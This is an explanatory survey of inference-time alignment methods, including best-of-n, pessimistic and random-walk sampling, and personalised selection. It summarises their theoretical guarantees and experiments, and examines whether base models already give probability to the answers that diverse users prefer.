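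This is a worst-case result, so not every reward model with this error causes such a loss, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may be too cautious a measure. But for the same error, the possible loss is larger for unusual preferences. If the base model gives the wanted responses total probability p, a policy that always returns them in their base proportions has a coverage coefficient of 1/p. To keep √(ε²/p) below 0.1 when p is 0.001, the mean squared error must be below 0.00001. A rarer answer therefore needs a more accurate reward model as well as more samples, and the reward model will have had fewer examples of it to learn from.

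### Two opposing terms for best-of-n

For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

C · ln(1/ε)/n + ε · √n

once n is somewhat larger than C · ln(1/ε). The term with n in the denominator is the cost of failing to draw a response as good as the comparator's. It shrinks as n grows. The term with √n is the cost of trusting wrong scores. Best-of-n never has a density ratio above n, so its coverage coefficient is also at most n, and the inequality above limits its average scoring error to ε√n.

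With C = 25, ε = 0.01 and the constants dropped, the terms are as follows:

| n | Missing good responses | Trusting wrong scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.576 | 0.141 | 0.717 |
| 800 | 0.144 | 0.283 | 0.427 |
| 2,000 | 0.058 | 0.447 | 0.505 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.000 | 1.012 |

These figures show how the guarantee changes with n, but they don't estimate a real system's regret. At n = 10,000 the total exceeds the range of the reward, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible regret. At n = 800, the three-reply example's actual regret is about 0.06, far below the guaranteed limit.

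Even with the best choice of n, the regret guarantee for best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the limit for all algorithms shrinks in proportion to ε. If the reward model's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the best-of-n guarantee would improve only about a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues show that this gap is in best-of-n itself, not just in their proof. For every n, they construct a case with good average coverage in which best-of-n has a regret of roughly ε^(2/3) or more. The gap arises because raising n finds better responses but also removes the only restraint on how far the output can move toward rare, overrated ones.

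Best-of-n does better when the comparator's largest density ratio, C∞, is small as well as its average. The regret from missing good responses then falls as exp(−n/C∞). The comparator that always gives the good reply has a ratio of 25 everywhere, so C∞ is also 25. At n = 115 the two terms are 0.01 and 0.107, for a total of about 0.12, and regret now shrinks in proportion to ε, up to a logarithmic factor. But C∞ can be exponentially large even when C is small.

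### InferenceTimePessimism

To close the gap, Huang and colleagues separate the number of samples from the steering strength. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the usual objective's KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence. This divergence is half the base-model average of (w − 1)², where w is again the density ratio. For the steered policy it equals (C − 1)/2, so the penalty directly limits C, which magnifies scoring errors. The algorithm is pessimistic because it discounts high scores on responses for which the reward model has little support.

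The solution is short to derive. For each response, the marginal gain from raising w is the learned score minus β(w − 1), where β is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum this gain must be the same for every response that keeps a positive weight, which gives

w(y) = max{[score(y) − λ]/β, 0}

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. A response that scores below λ gets a weight of zero, and above λ, the weight grows linearly with the score. Under a KL tilt, it would grow exponentially.

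The algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average weight of these responses is 1. This takes little more than sorting the scores.
3. Compute M, the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Draw more responses and accept each with probability w(y)/M. Return the first one accepted, or a final draw from the base model if none of the n attempts succeeds.

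In the three-reply example, the theoretical choice of β, ignoring constants, is ε/√C = 0.002. This gives λ = 0.751, a weight of 24.7 for the good reply and 124.7 for the faulty one, so M is also 124.7. The program rejects ordinary replies, accepts a good reply 20 per cent of the time and always accepts a faulty one. Faulty replies make up only 1.2 per cent of the output because the language model rarely produces them. The average true reward is 0.790, slightly above the best that best-of-n can achieve. Getting an accepted reply takes about 125 draws on average, plus those used to estimate λ.

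Extra samples improve the estimate of λ and make the program more likely to accept one, but they don't strengthen the steering. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every sufficiently large n, regret is at most a constant times √(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β. With the right β, all three terms are equal, and the total is within a constant factor of the limit for all algorithms. They call the method scaling-monotonic, although performance that starts above the guarantee can still decline toward it as samples are added.

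Setting β too low brings reward hacking back. Below β = 0.00002, λ rises above 0.8 in the example, and the program accepts only faulty replies. The right value depends on C and ε, which a developer normally doesn't know. Still, Huang and colleagues argue that β is easier to tune than n, because its effect doesn't change with the computing budget.

The number of samples the algorithm needs grows roughly as 1/β, while rejection sampling from a KL tilt can need as many as exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, that is about 10 samples compared with as many as 22,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm uses only samples and scores, so an outside developer who sees only text can run it.

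### What the experiments found

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and college mathematics and chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question with small open models and scored them with four public reward models, ranging from 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters. They then simulated each method on random subsets of these responses.

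The table gives results for Mistral-7B with a budget of 8,192 responses. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from the base model.

| Task | Reward model | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (smallest) | +4.2 | −12.1 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-RM | +25.4 | +22.5 |
| GSM8K | Llama-RM | +57.3 | +58.3 |
| GSM8K | ArmoRM (largest) | +53.2 | +63.7 |
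| MATH | OASST (smallest) | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| MATH | Gemma-RM | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| MATH | Llama-RM | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| MATH | ArmoRM (largest) | +91.4 | +102.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 did worse than not selecting, while pessimism produced a small gain. The same happened with Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K, where best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent and pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent. With better reward models, pessimism's advantage mostly disappeared. Best-of-n was clearly ahead with ArmoRM on GSM8K, where the standard errors were below 2 points. Many of the other differences, including most on MMLU, were within the margin of error.

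The comparison also favours pessimism because the table uses the best β for each setting but fixes n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as their method. They suspect this is because the answers were simply right or wrong. The best policy then chooses among correct answers in their base proportions, so its largest density ratio equals its average, and the more favourable guarantee for best-of-n applies.

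They also looked at one GSM8K question in detail. Of Gemma-2-2B's responses, the one ArmoRM scored highest was correct. With a large n, the selected response would therefore always be correct, and caution about high scores could not improve the selection. A trial on open-ended instructions would have been a better test of the theory, but it used only 128 prompts and was too noisy to separate the methods.

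### Is tuned best-of-n optimal after all?

Adam Block, who co-wrote that work, revisited the question with Ved Sriraman in 2026. Their paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argues that the case against best-of-n depends on measuring the wrong things. Outside tasks with checkable answers, nobody observes a numerical true reward. People compare pairs of responses, developers train reward models on those comparisons, and evaluators report how often one system's responses beat another's. The paper therefore takes the win rate against the base model, judged by the true reward, as the goal.

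It changes the measure of reward-model error to match. The pairwise error, ε_pw, is the probability that the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two base responses is better, counting a disagreement about a tie as half. In general, neither the pairwise error nor the squared error bounds the other. Doubling every score changes neither the pairwise error nor the response that best-of-n chooses, but it can greatly increase the squared error. Conversely, if most responses have almost the same true reward, a little noise in the scores barely affects the squared error but puts many pairs in the wrong order.

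The paper also replaces the average density ratio with a measure that depends on a cutoff M:

E_M = sum over responses of max{π*(y) − M · π_ref(y), 0}

This is the part of the comparator's probability that reweighting cannot reproduce if no density ratio may exceed M. For a comparator that always returns reply C in the four-reply example, E_100 is 1 − 100 × 0.001 = 0.9, and E_1,000 is zero.

With constants dropped, the proof bounds the win-rate regret of best-of-n, for any M, by

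(M + n) · ε_pw + E_M + exp(−n/M)

The first term accounts for wrong comparisons, and the last two account for failing to reach responses like the comparator's. In the three-reply example, ε_pw is about 0.0001, and M = 25 is enough to make E_M zero for the comparator that always gives the good reply. The bound is about 0.03 at n = 230 but above 1 at n = 10,000, so reward hacking remains possible when n is too large.

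The paper then proves that no algorithm that works by sampling and scoring can guarantee a regret below roughly the smallest value of M · ε_pw + E_M over all M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit and uses close to the minimum number of samples.

| | Huang and colleagues | *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
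| Reward-model error | Mean squared error | Share of pairs ranked differently |
| Coverage of the comparator | Average density ratio | Probability above a ratio of M |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with n too large | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

The two results are compatible. They differ mainly because the goal changed from average reward to win rate, and a win counts the same whatever its margin. Reply C has a win rate of 99.95 per cent against the base model, and would still have it if its reward were 200 instead of 2. According to the 2026 paper, lower bounds for average reward rely on rare responses with very large rewards, and such responses hardly affect a win rate.

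Which goal is better depends on the user. Win rate suits a choice between two acceptable styles, where nobody could say how many points better one is. It seems less suitable for someone who can't use most of the model's answers, such as those in the wrong language, because the size of the improvement is then what matters. The 2026 paper's counterargument would be that no one has a trustworthy scale for measuring that size. Both theories agree about rare answers, however. If the wanted responses have a probability of 0.001, M has to be close to 1,000, and the pairwise error must be about 0.0001 or less to keep M · ε_pw below 0.1.

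To prevent reward hacking at large n, the paper proposes drawing n replies, as in best-of-n, but returning one at random from the top n/M. With M = 50 and n = 10,000, the program picks from the 200 highest-scoring replies. In the three-reply example, about one of these would be faulty, so the average true reward would be 0.796, compared with 0.294 for ordinary best-of-10,000. The density ratio stays close to M or below it however large n becomes, and the paper bounds the regret by E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/n, again without constants. M still needs tuning, because at M = 10,000 the top group would often consist of a single faulty reply.

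The paper also shows that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse on win rate than this variant. In constructed cases, its regret can be larger by any factor, even when both methods use their best settings. The paper supports its claims with proofs, not experiments. According to the paper, the earlier experiments mostly favour tuned best-of-n, on either accuracy or number of samples.

The guarantees are weaker when the opponent is not the base model, as in the many benchmarks that compare responses with those of a strong outside model. The paper extends its results to this case only if the opponent never gives a response more than L times the probability that the base model gives it. The loss from wrong comparisons then grows by a factor of L, which could be very large if the strong model answers quite differently from the base model.

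### Sampling from a fixed target

Another way to keep extra computation from strengthening the steering is to fix the tilted distribution as the target and use more samples only to approximate it better. Faria and Smith's QAlign (*Sample, Don't Search*, 2025) does this. Like Rohatgi and colleagues' VGB, it is a random walk that converges to the tilted distribution, but it moves between complete responses, so it can use an ordinary reward model.

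The walk starts with a response from the base model. At each step, the program picks a random position in the current response, keeps everything before it, and has the base model write a new ending. It accepts the new response with probability

min{1, exp[(new reward − old reward)/β] · (old length/new length)}

and otherwise keeps the old one. At β = 0.5, a new response of the same length that scores half a point lower has a 37 per cent chance of acceptance. The length ratio corrects for the fact that a longer response offers more positions at which to restart. The base model's probabilities don't appear in the formula because the same model wrote both endings, so its probabilities cancel. QAlign therefore needs only the ability to continue a given text, not access to logits.

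Best-of-n has no such fixed target. Faria and Smith show that, under strong assumptions about the distribution of rewards, its output resembles a tilt whose β falls as n rises. Drawing more samples therefore weakens the penalty, whether or not the reward model is accurate enough to justify it. If base rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their formula gives a β of about 0.62σ at n = 16 and 0.32σ at n = 1,000.

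A fixed target limits the damage from scoring errors only if the target is sensible. In the three-reply example, a tilt with β = 0.1 gives the faulty reply 1.8 per cent of the time, but one with β = 0.02 gives it 98 per cent of the time. A perfect sampler would reproduce either rate. Faria and Smith chose β so that the walk accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems. That acceptance rate keeps the walk moving but doesn't measure how reliable the reward model is.

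QAlign also chooses its final answer by agreement among the responses visited by the walk, rather than by highest score. For questions with a definite answer, it takes a majority vote. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response whose wording overlaps most with the others. An occasional overrated response is therefore unlikely to become the final answer.

In the main experiment, Faria and Smith used Tülu 3, an open family of models, with a general-purpose reward model and 1,024 responses per question. The scores are percentages:

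| Benchmark | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Vote weighted by reward | QAlign | Preference-tuned model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

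QAlign beat best-of-n by 13.6 points on average, but a plain majority vote, which ignores the reward model, also beat best-of-n by 8.8 points. QAlign's 4.8-point lead over majority vote is better evidence that the random walk itself helps. QAlign also had a higher average than a version of the model further trained on preferences, but only because of MATH500 and TruthfulQA. The trained model was slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks.

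Another experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained for mathematics. On GSM8K, best-of-n was ahead of QAlign at first but got worse as the number of samples grew, while QAlign kept improving. The reward model was less reliable on variants of the problems with changed numbers and added irrelevant clauses. Best-of-n and the weighted vote were affected most, and QAlign needed a lot of compute just to match an ordinary majority vote.

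Voting is a doubtful safeguard when preferences are unusual. It protects against rare bad responses by favouring what most samples have in common, but a wanted response may be just as rare. Voting can select such responses only if the tilt first makes them common, which requires a low β and therefore a reliable reward model. The walk has one advantage over independent draws, since it can keep a good opening and retry the ending.

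### Learning the reward from examples

These results all take the reward model as given and assume something about its accuracy. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* instead studies when a system can learn to select good responses from labelled examples alone. In its setting, each response is either good or bad, and the base model produces a good one with probability at least γ for almost every prompt. The training data consist of prompts, each with k responses from the base model labelled good or bad. Given k responses to a new prompt, the system must pick a good one.

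Whether this is possible depends on the set of reward functions that might be the true one. The paper measures the richness of this set by its alignment dimension. Take d triples, each with a prompt and two responses. The set shatters these triples if, for every way of choosing one response from each, it contains a reward function that makes all the chosen responses good and all the others bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the set shatters some d triples. The paper proves that a system can learn to select good responses, to any desired accuracy and confidence, exactly when the alignment dimension is finite.

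Choosing a good response can be easier than learning the reward. Suppose that every prompt has the same two possible responses, that the first is always good, and that whether the second is good varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt. No finite amount of data is enough to predict the second response's reward on new prompts. A reward model that fits the data perfectly may still rate both responses as good on a new prompt where the second is bad, and best-of-n may then return the second. But a system that returns the first response whenever it appears among the samples needs no training data to succeed.

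Pessimism can fail here too. In another example, the first response is good and the second is bad on every prompt except one, where the roles are reversed, and the system doesn't know which prompt that is. A cautious system that accepts a response only if every reward function consistent with the data rates it as good would reject both responses on a new prompt, since either might be the bad one. Always preferring the first response would be right on every prompt but one, and training examples would reveal the exception if it came up often.

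The paper's own method learns to compare responses instead of scoring them. It trains on pairs with one good and one bad response, then compares every pair among the k candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins. If it judges every good-bad pair correctly, the winner must be good, because with B bad candidates, each good one wins at least B comparisons, while a bad one can beat only the B − 1 other bad ones.

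This guarantee requires many more candidates and much more training data when good responses are rare. For a 90 per cent success rate, the theorem requires k = (1/γ) · ln 20 candidates, which is about 60 if γ is 0.05 and about 3,000 if γ is 0.001. The number of pairs to compare rises from 1,770 to about 4.5 million, and a single wrong comparison can change the winner. The required training data grows roughly with k², so the smaller γ requires about 2,500 times as many labelled prompts. The paper proves that this much data is enough but does not show that it is necessary.

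## Do base models already contain the answers a new deployment wants?

The number of samples a steering method needs and the accuracy its reward model must have both depend on how much probability the base model gives to the answers users want. Nobody knows that probability in advance for a new group of users.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss", and would like a reply that affirms their faith. The chatbot might give secular advice instead for any of three reasons. The base model may be unable to give a religious reply under its decoding rule, so no reweighting will produce one. It may give one rarely, so getting one takes many samples. Or it may give one fairly often, but the reward model scores the secular replies higher. The user sees the same advice in all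 three cases, but each has a different remedy, and most studies of the question test only one of the three cases.

### How few tokens alignment training changes

The best-known evidence that base models already contain the right answers comes from comparing models before and after alignment training (instruction tuning, with or without RLHF). In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) generated a trained model's answers to 1,000 instructions, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned model the instruction and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the trained model's next token.

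The untuned Llama-2-7B gave first place to the token its chat version ranked first at 77.7 per cent of positions, and placed that token in its top three at 92.2 per cent. Two other pairs of models of that size gave similar results. The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". Facts changed much less. In one answer, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length were the untuned model's first choices. The differences also shrank as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that the untuned model already has the knowledge it needs, and that alignment training mostly teaches it the style of an assistant.

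Fei and colleagues made similar measurements when they designed nudging. They used two much larger models (Llama-2-70B and Gemma-2-27B), one of similar size (OLMo-7B), and 200 examples each of arithmetic, general knowledge and open-ended instructions. The untuned model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11 per cent of positions, but these included over 80 per cent of the positions where the trained model's choice was outside the untuned model's top three. Alignment training therefore mostly changes choices the untuned model was unsure about, and a small adjustment to the probabilities can change those. At the remaining changed positions, the untuned model gave some other token a probability of at least 0.5.

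They also tested whether a small trained model could predict the large trained model's token at the changed positions. The small model's top three tokens included that token at anywhere from 38 per cent of these positions (OLMo on arithmetic) to 88 per cent (Gemma on arithmetic).

These models were trained to follow instructions, and other kinds of training may change a model more. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write long chains of reasoning with 1.5-billion-parameter models from the same family that lacked this training. The share of positions where the large and small models' most likely next tokens differed fell to about 20 per cent early in the response, then rose to about 30 per cent and stayed there. Most of the differences were words such as "wait" and "perhaps", often at the start of a sentence.

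The difference in size may explain part of this disagreement, but not all of it, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reasoning training agreed with the large one much more closely from the start. The pattern that Lin and colleagues found may therefore not hold for training with another purpose, such as serving a community with unusual values.

### Why likely tokens can make an unlikely response

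In all three studies, the untuned model made each prediction from text the trained model had already written. When sampled on its own, the untuned model must generate the preceding text itself, and its probability of producing the same text is the product of the probabilities of each choice along the way.

Suppose that a trained model writes a 200-token answer, and that the untuned model ranks its tokens in roughly the proportions that Lin and colleagues found. Ranks don't determine probabilities, so the probabilities here are invented:

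| Untuned model's ranking | Number of tokens | Probability of each, untuned model | Probability of each, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 156 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Second or third | 29 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Lower | 15 | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The untuned model would write this answer with probability 0.9^156 × 0.2^29 × 0.02^15, or about one in 10^53. Any particular 200-token string is improbable, so the fair comparison is with the trained model's probability of writing the same answer, which is about one in 10^13. The density ratio is therefore about 10^40. Best-of-n multiplies any probability by at most n, so it would need at least 10^40 samples to make this answer as likely as it is under the trained model, even though 92.5 per cent of the tokens are among the untuned model's top three.

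That figure greatly exaggerates the difficulty for a real user, who would accept many other wordings. It is more useful to count the choices that an acceptable answer can't do without. Suppose that the base model makes each of these with probability 0.02, and that everything else in the answer follows naturally:

| Necessary choices | Base probability of an acceptable answer | Samples for a 50% chance |
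|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | about 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,500 | about 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | about 87,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 312 million | about 217 million |

Sampling can find a suitable answer in few tries if the opening words largely determine the rest. Lin and colleagues note that an untuned model can write a fluent answer once the text begins "Thank you for asking! The". A religious reply to someone in mourning may well work the same way, because a model that has begun writing about faith will probably continue to do so. A preference that requires a separate unusual choice in every paragraph takes far more samples to satisfy.

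The token studies are more encouraging for methods that steer during generation. A guided decoder or a pair of small tuned models can correct each token as it is chosen, so the base model predicts later tokens after a suitable opening, as in Lin and colleagues' test. In the invented example, the largest correction at any position is a factor of 0.6/0.02 = 30. But a token's rank gives little idea of how large the correction must be. A token ranked fourth has a probability of at most one quarter, but it could be one in a million.

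### How model answers compare with what people prefer

The token studies test whether an untuned model already contains the answers an ordinary assistant would give. But a new deployment often starts from a model that is already an ordinary assistant, and its users want different answers. Zhang and colleagues study a situation closer to this one.

The survey covered 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, drawn by the polling company YouGov. It used two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual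 autonomy.

Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four replies. Two replies reflected opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. About 70 per cent of the prompts used the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the main analysis covers these.

Zhang and colleagues then had 21 language models answer the same prompts 20 times each at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o judged whether each answer leaned to one side of the balanced reply or the other. GPT-4o was right 80 to 91 per cent of the time on replies whose leaning the researchers had already labelled.

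People's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, and the overall pattern was similar in all of them. The models varied far less, and in English nearly all of their average scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each dimension and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both.

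The models do not necessarily fail the other 59 per cent, because the main analysis leaves out every choice of Llama's default reply. People picked that reply 61 per cent of the time in the United States, 53 in Italy, 51 in France, 45 in Brazil and 35 in India. All five figures are above the 25 per cent expected from picking randomly among four replies. Zhang and colleagues left the default out because it usually leaned towards self-expression, which gave people who wanted that value two replies to choose from. When they put it back, a sizeable share of people in each country still preferred survival values.

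An average can also obscure answers that a model gives only occasionally, so figures from sets of four samples are more useful for steering. Averaged across the models, 15 per cent of these sets included at least one traditional answer and 30 per cent included at least one survival answer. If every prompt had the same chance and the samples were independent, a single sample would be traditional about 4 per cent of the time, because 1 − 0.96^4 is about 0.15. Sixteen samples would then include a traditional answer 48 per cent of the time, and 100 samples would include one 98 per cent of the time. Best-of-n with a suitable reward model could serve these users with a moderate amount of compute.

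The same 15 per cent could also arise if a model always gave a traditional answer to 15 per cent of the prompts and never gave one to the rest, in which case extra samples would not help. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between, as it was for mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the models have learned about the missing values but don't express them by default, since a prompt that asks for diverse values brings out many more of them. This makes it more likely that the models rarely express these values than that they cannot. But the new prompt changes the base distribution, so the result doesn't show how probable the values were under the old prompt. When prompted in Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Raising the temperature from zero to one made word choice more random but did not reliably produce more variety in values.

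Rare answers also make the reward model harder to train, because developers usually train it on comparisons between sampled replies. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with an AI judge that always preferred one of the four values. The judge chose among replies to prompts from PRISM, a collection of human preferences, and the researchers fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. When the replies were ordinary samples, whether from one model or 21, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on the preferred value only about half the time. The replies seldom differed in that value, so the judge's choices carried little information about it. A reward model trained on the same comparisons would probably learn just as little, and might then fail to recognise the rare traditional answer.

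To provide better data, Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a set of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Most of the replies came from a model instructed to write several different replies at once.

### How much variety a model's samples contain

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much models' responses vary, but not whose values the responses reflect. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, sampled 50 responses to each from every model, and reported detailed results for 25 models. They used a separate program to turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared these lists on a scale where 1 means identical.

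When a single model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models wrote that time is a river.

The decoding rule may explain some of this. Jiang and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, which makes some rare responses impossible. They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a truncation rule whose threshold depends on the model's confidence, and 61.2 per cent of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

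In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that these numbers lack a proper comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with responses to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs also had a similarity above 0.8. The 61.2 per cent that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times as high, so this does not explain all of the repetition. Neither paper has a usable set of human answers to the same requests, so their results cannot show whether models vary less than people do.

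Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 more recent models and had another model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. The other metaphors used 36 different comparisons, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier, and 23 of the 36 appeared in fewer than seven responses each. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that steering methods that leave the weights unchanged have alternatives to draw on, because these already appear under the default prompt.

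That holds for the 15 models as a group, but a deployment usually uses only one. A comparison that appears in 7 of the 750 responses could come entirely from one model that uses it 14 per cent of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether each model has its own range of rare ideas. Also, 26 of the 37 rare comparisons appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors. A user who wanted a single metaphor other than a river might need far more samples than the pooled figures suggest.

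### Whether a scorer can recognise what someone wants

Even if good answers are among the samples, something has to pick them out. Jiang and colleagues tested how well six leading reward models and four language models acting as judges could do this. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs, and compared these with the models' scores. The scores tracked the average human rating less well for responses on which people disagreed and for responses that people rated about equally.

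Some of the second effect is probably statistical, because differences between nearly equal average ratings are largely noise that even an ideal scorer could not predict. The comparison with an average also doesn't test whether a scorer can learn the preferences of someone with unusual tastes, which is what matters most to that person.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tested this question in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, using one frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and nine datasets in which each target text came from a particular user. The tasks were short pieces of writing, longer answers to questions, and explanations of why a product suits someone. Each prompt included information about the user, such as earlier writing. The model generated N candidates per prompt, and the researchers scored each candidate by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the candidate and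 the user's actual text share in the same order.

When the selector had access to these scores, the chosen response kept getting closer to the user's text as N grew. When the selector was the best of four general-purpose reward models, the improvement levelled off almost immediately. Ma and colleagues conclude that the base model can already write well-personalised responses and that the difficulty is selecting them.

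The difference between the two selectors is good evidence that recognizing the right candidate is a problem. The steady rise is weaker evidence that the candidates include what users want, because the highest of N varying scores tends to rise with N even if every candidate is a poor match. Some of the gain must also come from candidates that share words with the user's text by chance.

A stricter test is to select candidates without seeing the user's text. Ma and colleagues trained a small network, with 1 to 30 million parameters, to predict a candidate's score from the base model's internal state after it had read the request, the user's profile and the candidate. The network outperformed all four reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on every dataset, and it kept improving as N grew. Luck can't explain this, so the match with a user's writing is at least partly predictable.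 The network might still have learned features of the whole dataset, such as the usual length of a reply, as well as individual taste. A full-sized reward model fine-tuned on the same candidates did even better, so general reward models evidently fail here because they lack suitable training data.

Ma and colleagues also used their network to steer a single response. When the base model is unsure of the next token, the program computes which change to the model's internal state would raise the predicted score and converts that change into additions to the logits. Steering recovered part of the benefit of best-of-n, but most of that benefit still required a pool of complete candidates. The program never intervenes where the base model is confident, so it can't help a user who dislikes something the model nearly always says.

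Other personalised decoders use different signals. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) trains a small set of extra weights for each user and favours tokens to which the personalised model assigns a higher probability than the base model does. This is the ratio of expert to anti-expert again, with the user's model as the expert. *EXACT* (2026) selects the user's recorded traits that are most relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt, which changes the base distribution itself.

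Experiments that balance several objectives on one frozen model have mostly used qualities that ordinary assistants already have. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. They showed that a decoder can trade one common quality for another without retraining, but they didn't test whether it can produce a rare one.

These experiments don't show that a model can't express a value, since a response that never appears in a finite number of samples may still have a small positive probability. Researchers could test this by adapting Lin and colleagues' procedure. They would feed the base model answers written by the intended users, instead of a trained model's answers, and check whether the decoding rule keeps each token. If it discards even one, the model can't produce that exact answer under that rule. If it keeps them all, the product of their probabilities is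 a lower bound on the total probability of acceptable answers. The bound from one answer would usually be too small to be useful, but the answer's least likely tokens would show where steering would have to raise probabilities the most.

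## Can prompting or training reach what reweighting cannot?

The limits on reweighting all concern one fixed distribution, the base model's responses to a particular prompt. Changing the prompt or the weights produces a different distribution, in which a response that was rare may be common.

### A new prompt replaces the base distribution

The x in π_ref(y | x) is the whole prompt, including any instructions and worked examples. Suppose a developer adds an instruction to the prompt in the four-reply example, and this raises C's probability from 0.001 to 0.2 but leaves the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged.

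| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability of C | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| Samples for a 50% chance of C | 693 | 4 |
| Samples for a 99% chance of C | 4,603 | 21 |
| Tokens for a 99% chance, at 300 per response | about 1.4 million | 6,300 |

Best-of-4 with the new prompt returns C 59 per cent of the time, which is 590 times C's probability under the old prompt. The n-fold limit still holds because it applies to distributions under the same prompt. C's probability under the new prompt is 0.2, and 0.59 is less than 4 × 0.2.

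The guarantees of best-of-n also apply only to the prompt in use. Best-of-4 stays within 0.64 nats of the base model under the new prompt, but in this example it is 3.6 nats from the base model under the old one. A developer who has measured how often the model makes a dangerous mistake with the old prompt has to measure again with the new one, because the old rate puts no limit on the new rate.

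Prompting can also reduce the reward model's worst-case scoring error. For a policy that always returns C, prompting lowers the coverage coefficient from 1,000 to 5, so this error, √(C · ε²), becomes about 14 times smaller. This assumes that the reward model is as accurate on the new responses as on the old ones.

A prompt can also raise a probability that is exactly zero. If top-k sampling rules out D because one of its tokens ranks too low, an instruction that lifts that token into the top k makes D possible. But unlike with a reweighting factor, nobody can calculate in advance how much an instruction will raise a probability, and some instructions will have no effect.

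A few examples in the prompt can have a large effect on an untuned model. Lin and colleagues report that a system prompt and as few as three fixed examples let untuned models match or surpass tuned ones such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-70B-chat. The style of the examples also matters. *RIDE* (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite question-and-answer examples in several styles, such as longer or more human in tone, and found that different styles improved different aspects of alignment.

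According to *Take Off the Training Wheels! Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment*, the examples become redundant once the model has written the first few tokens of its response. The paper's method therefore replaces them at that point with a vector, taken from the model's internal state, that stores what they conveyed. This fits the earlier evidence that the opening words often determine the rest. A preference that calls for an unusual choice in every paragraph might need the examples for longer.

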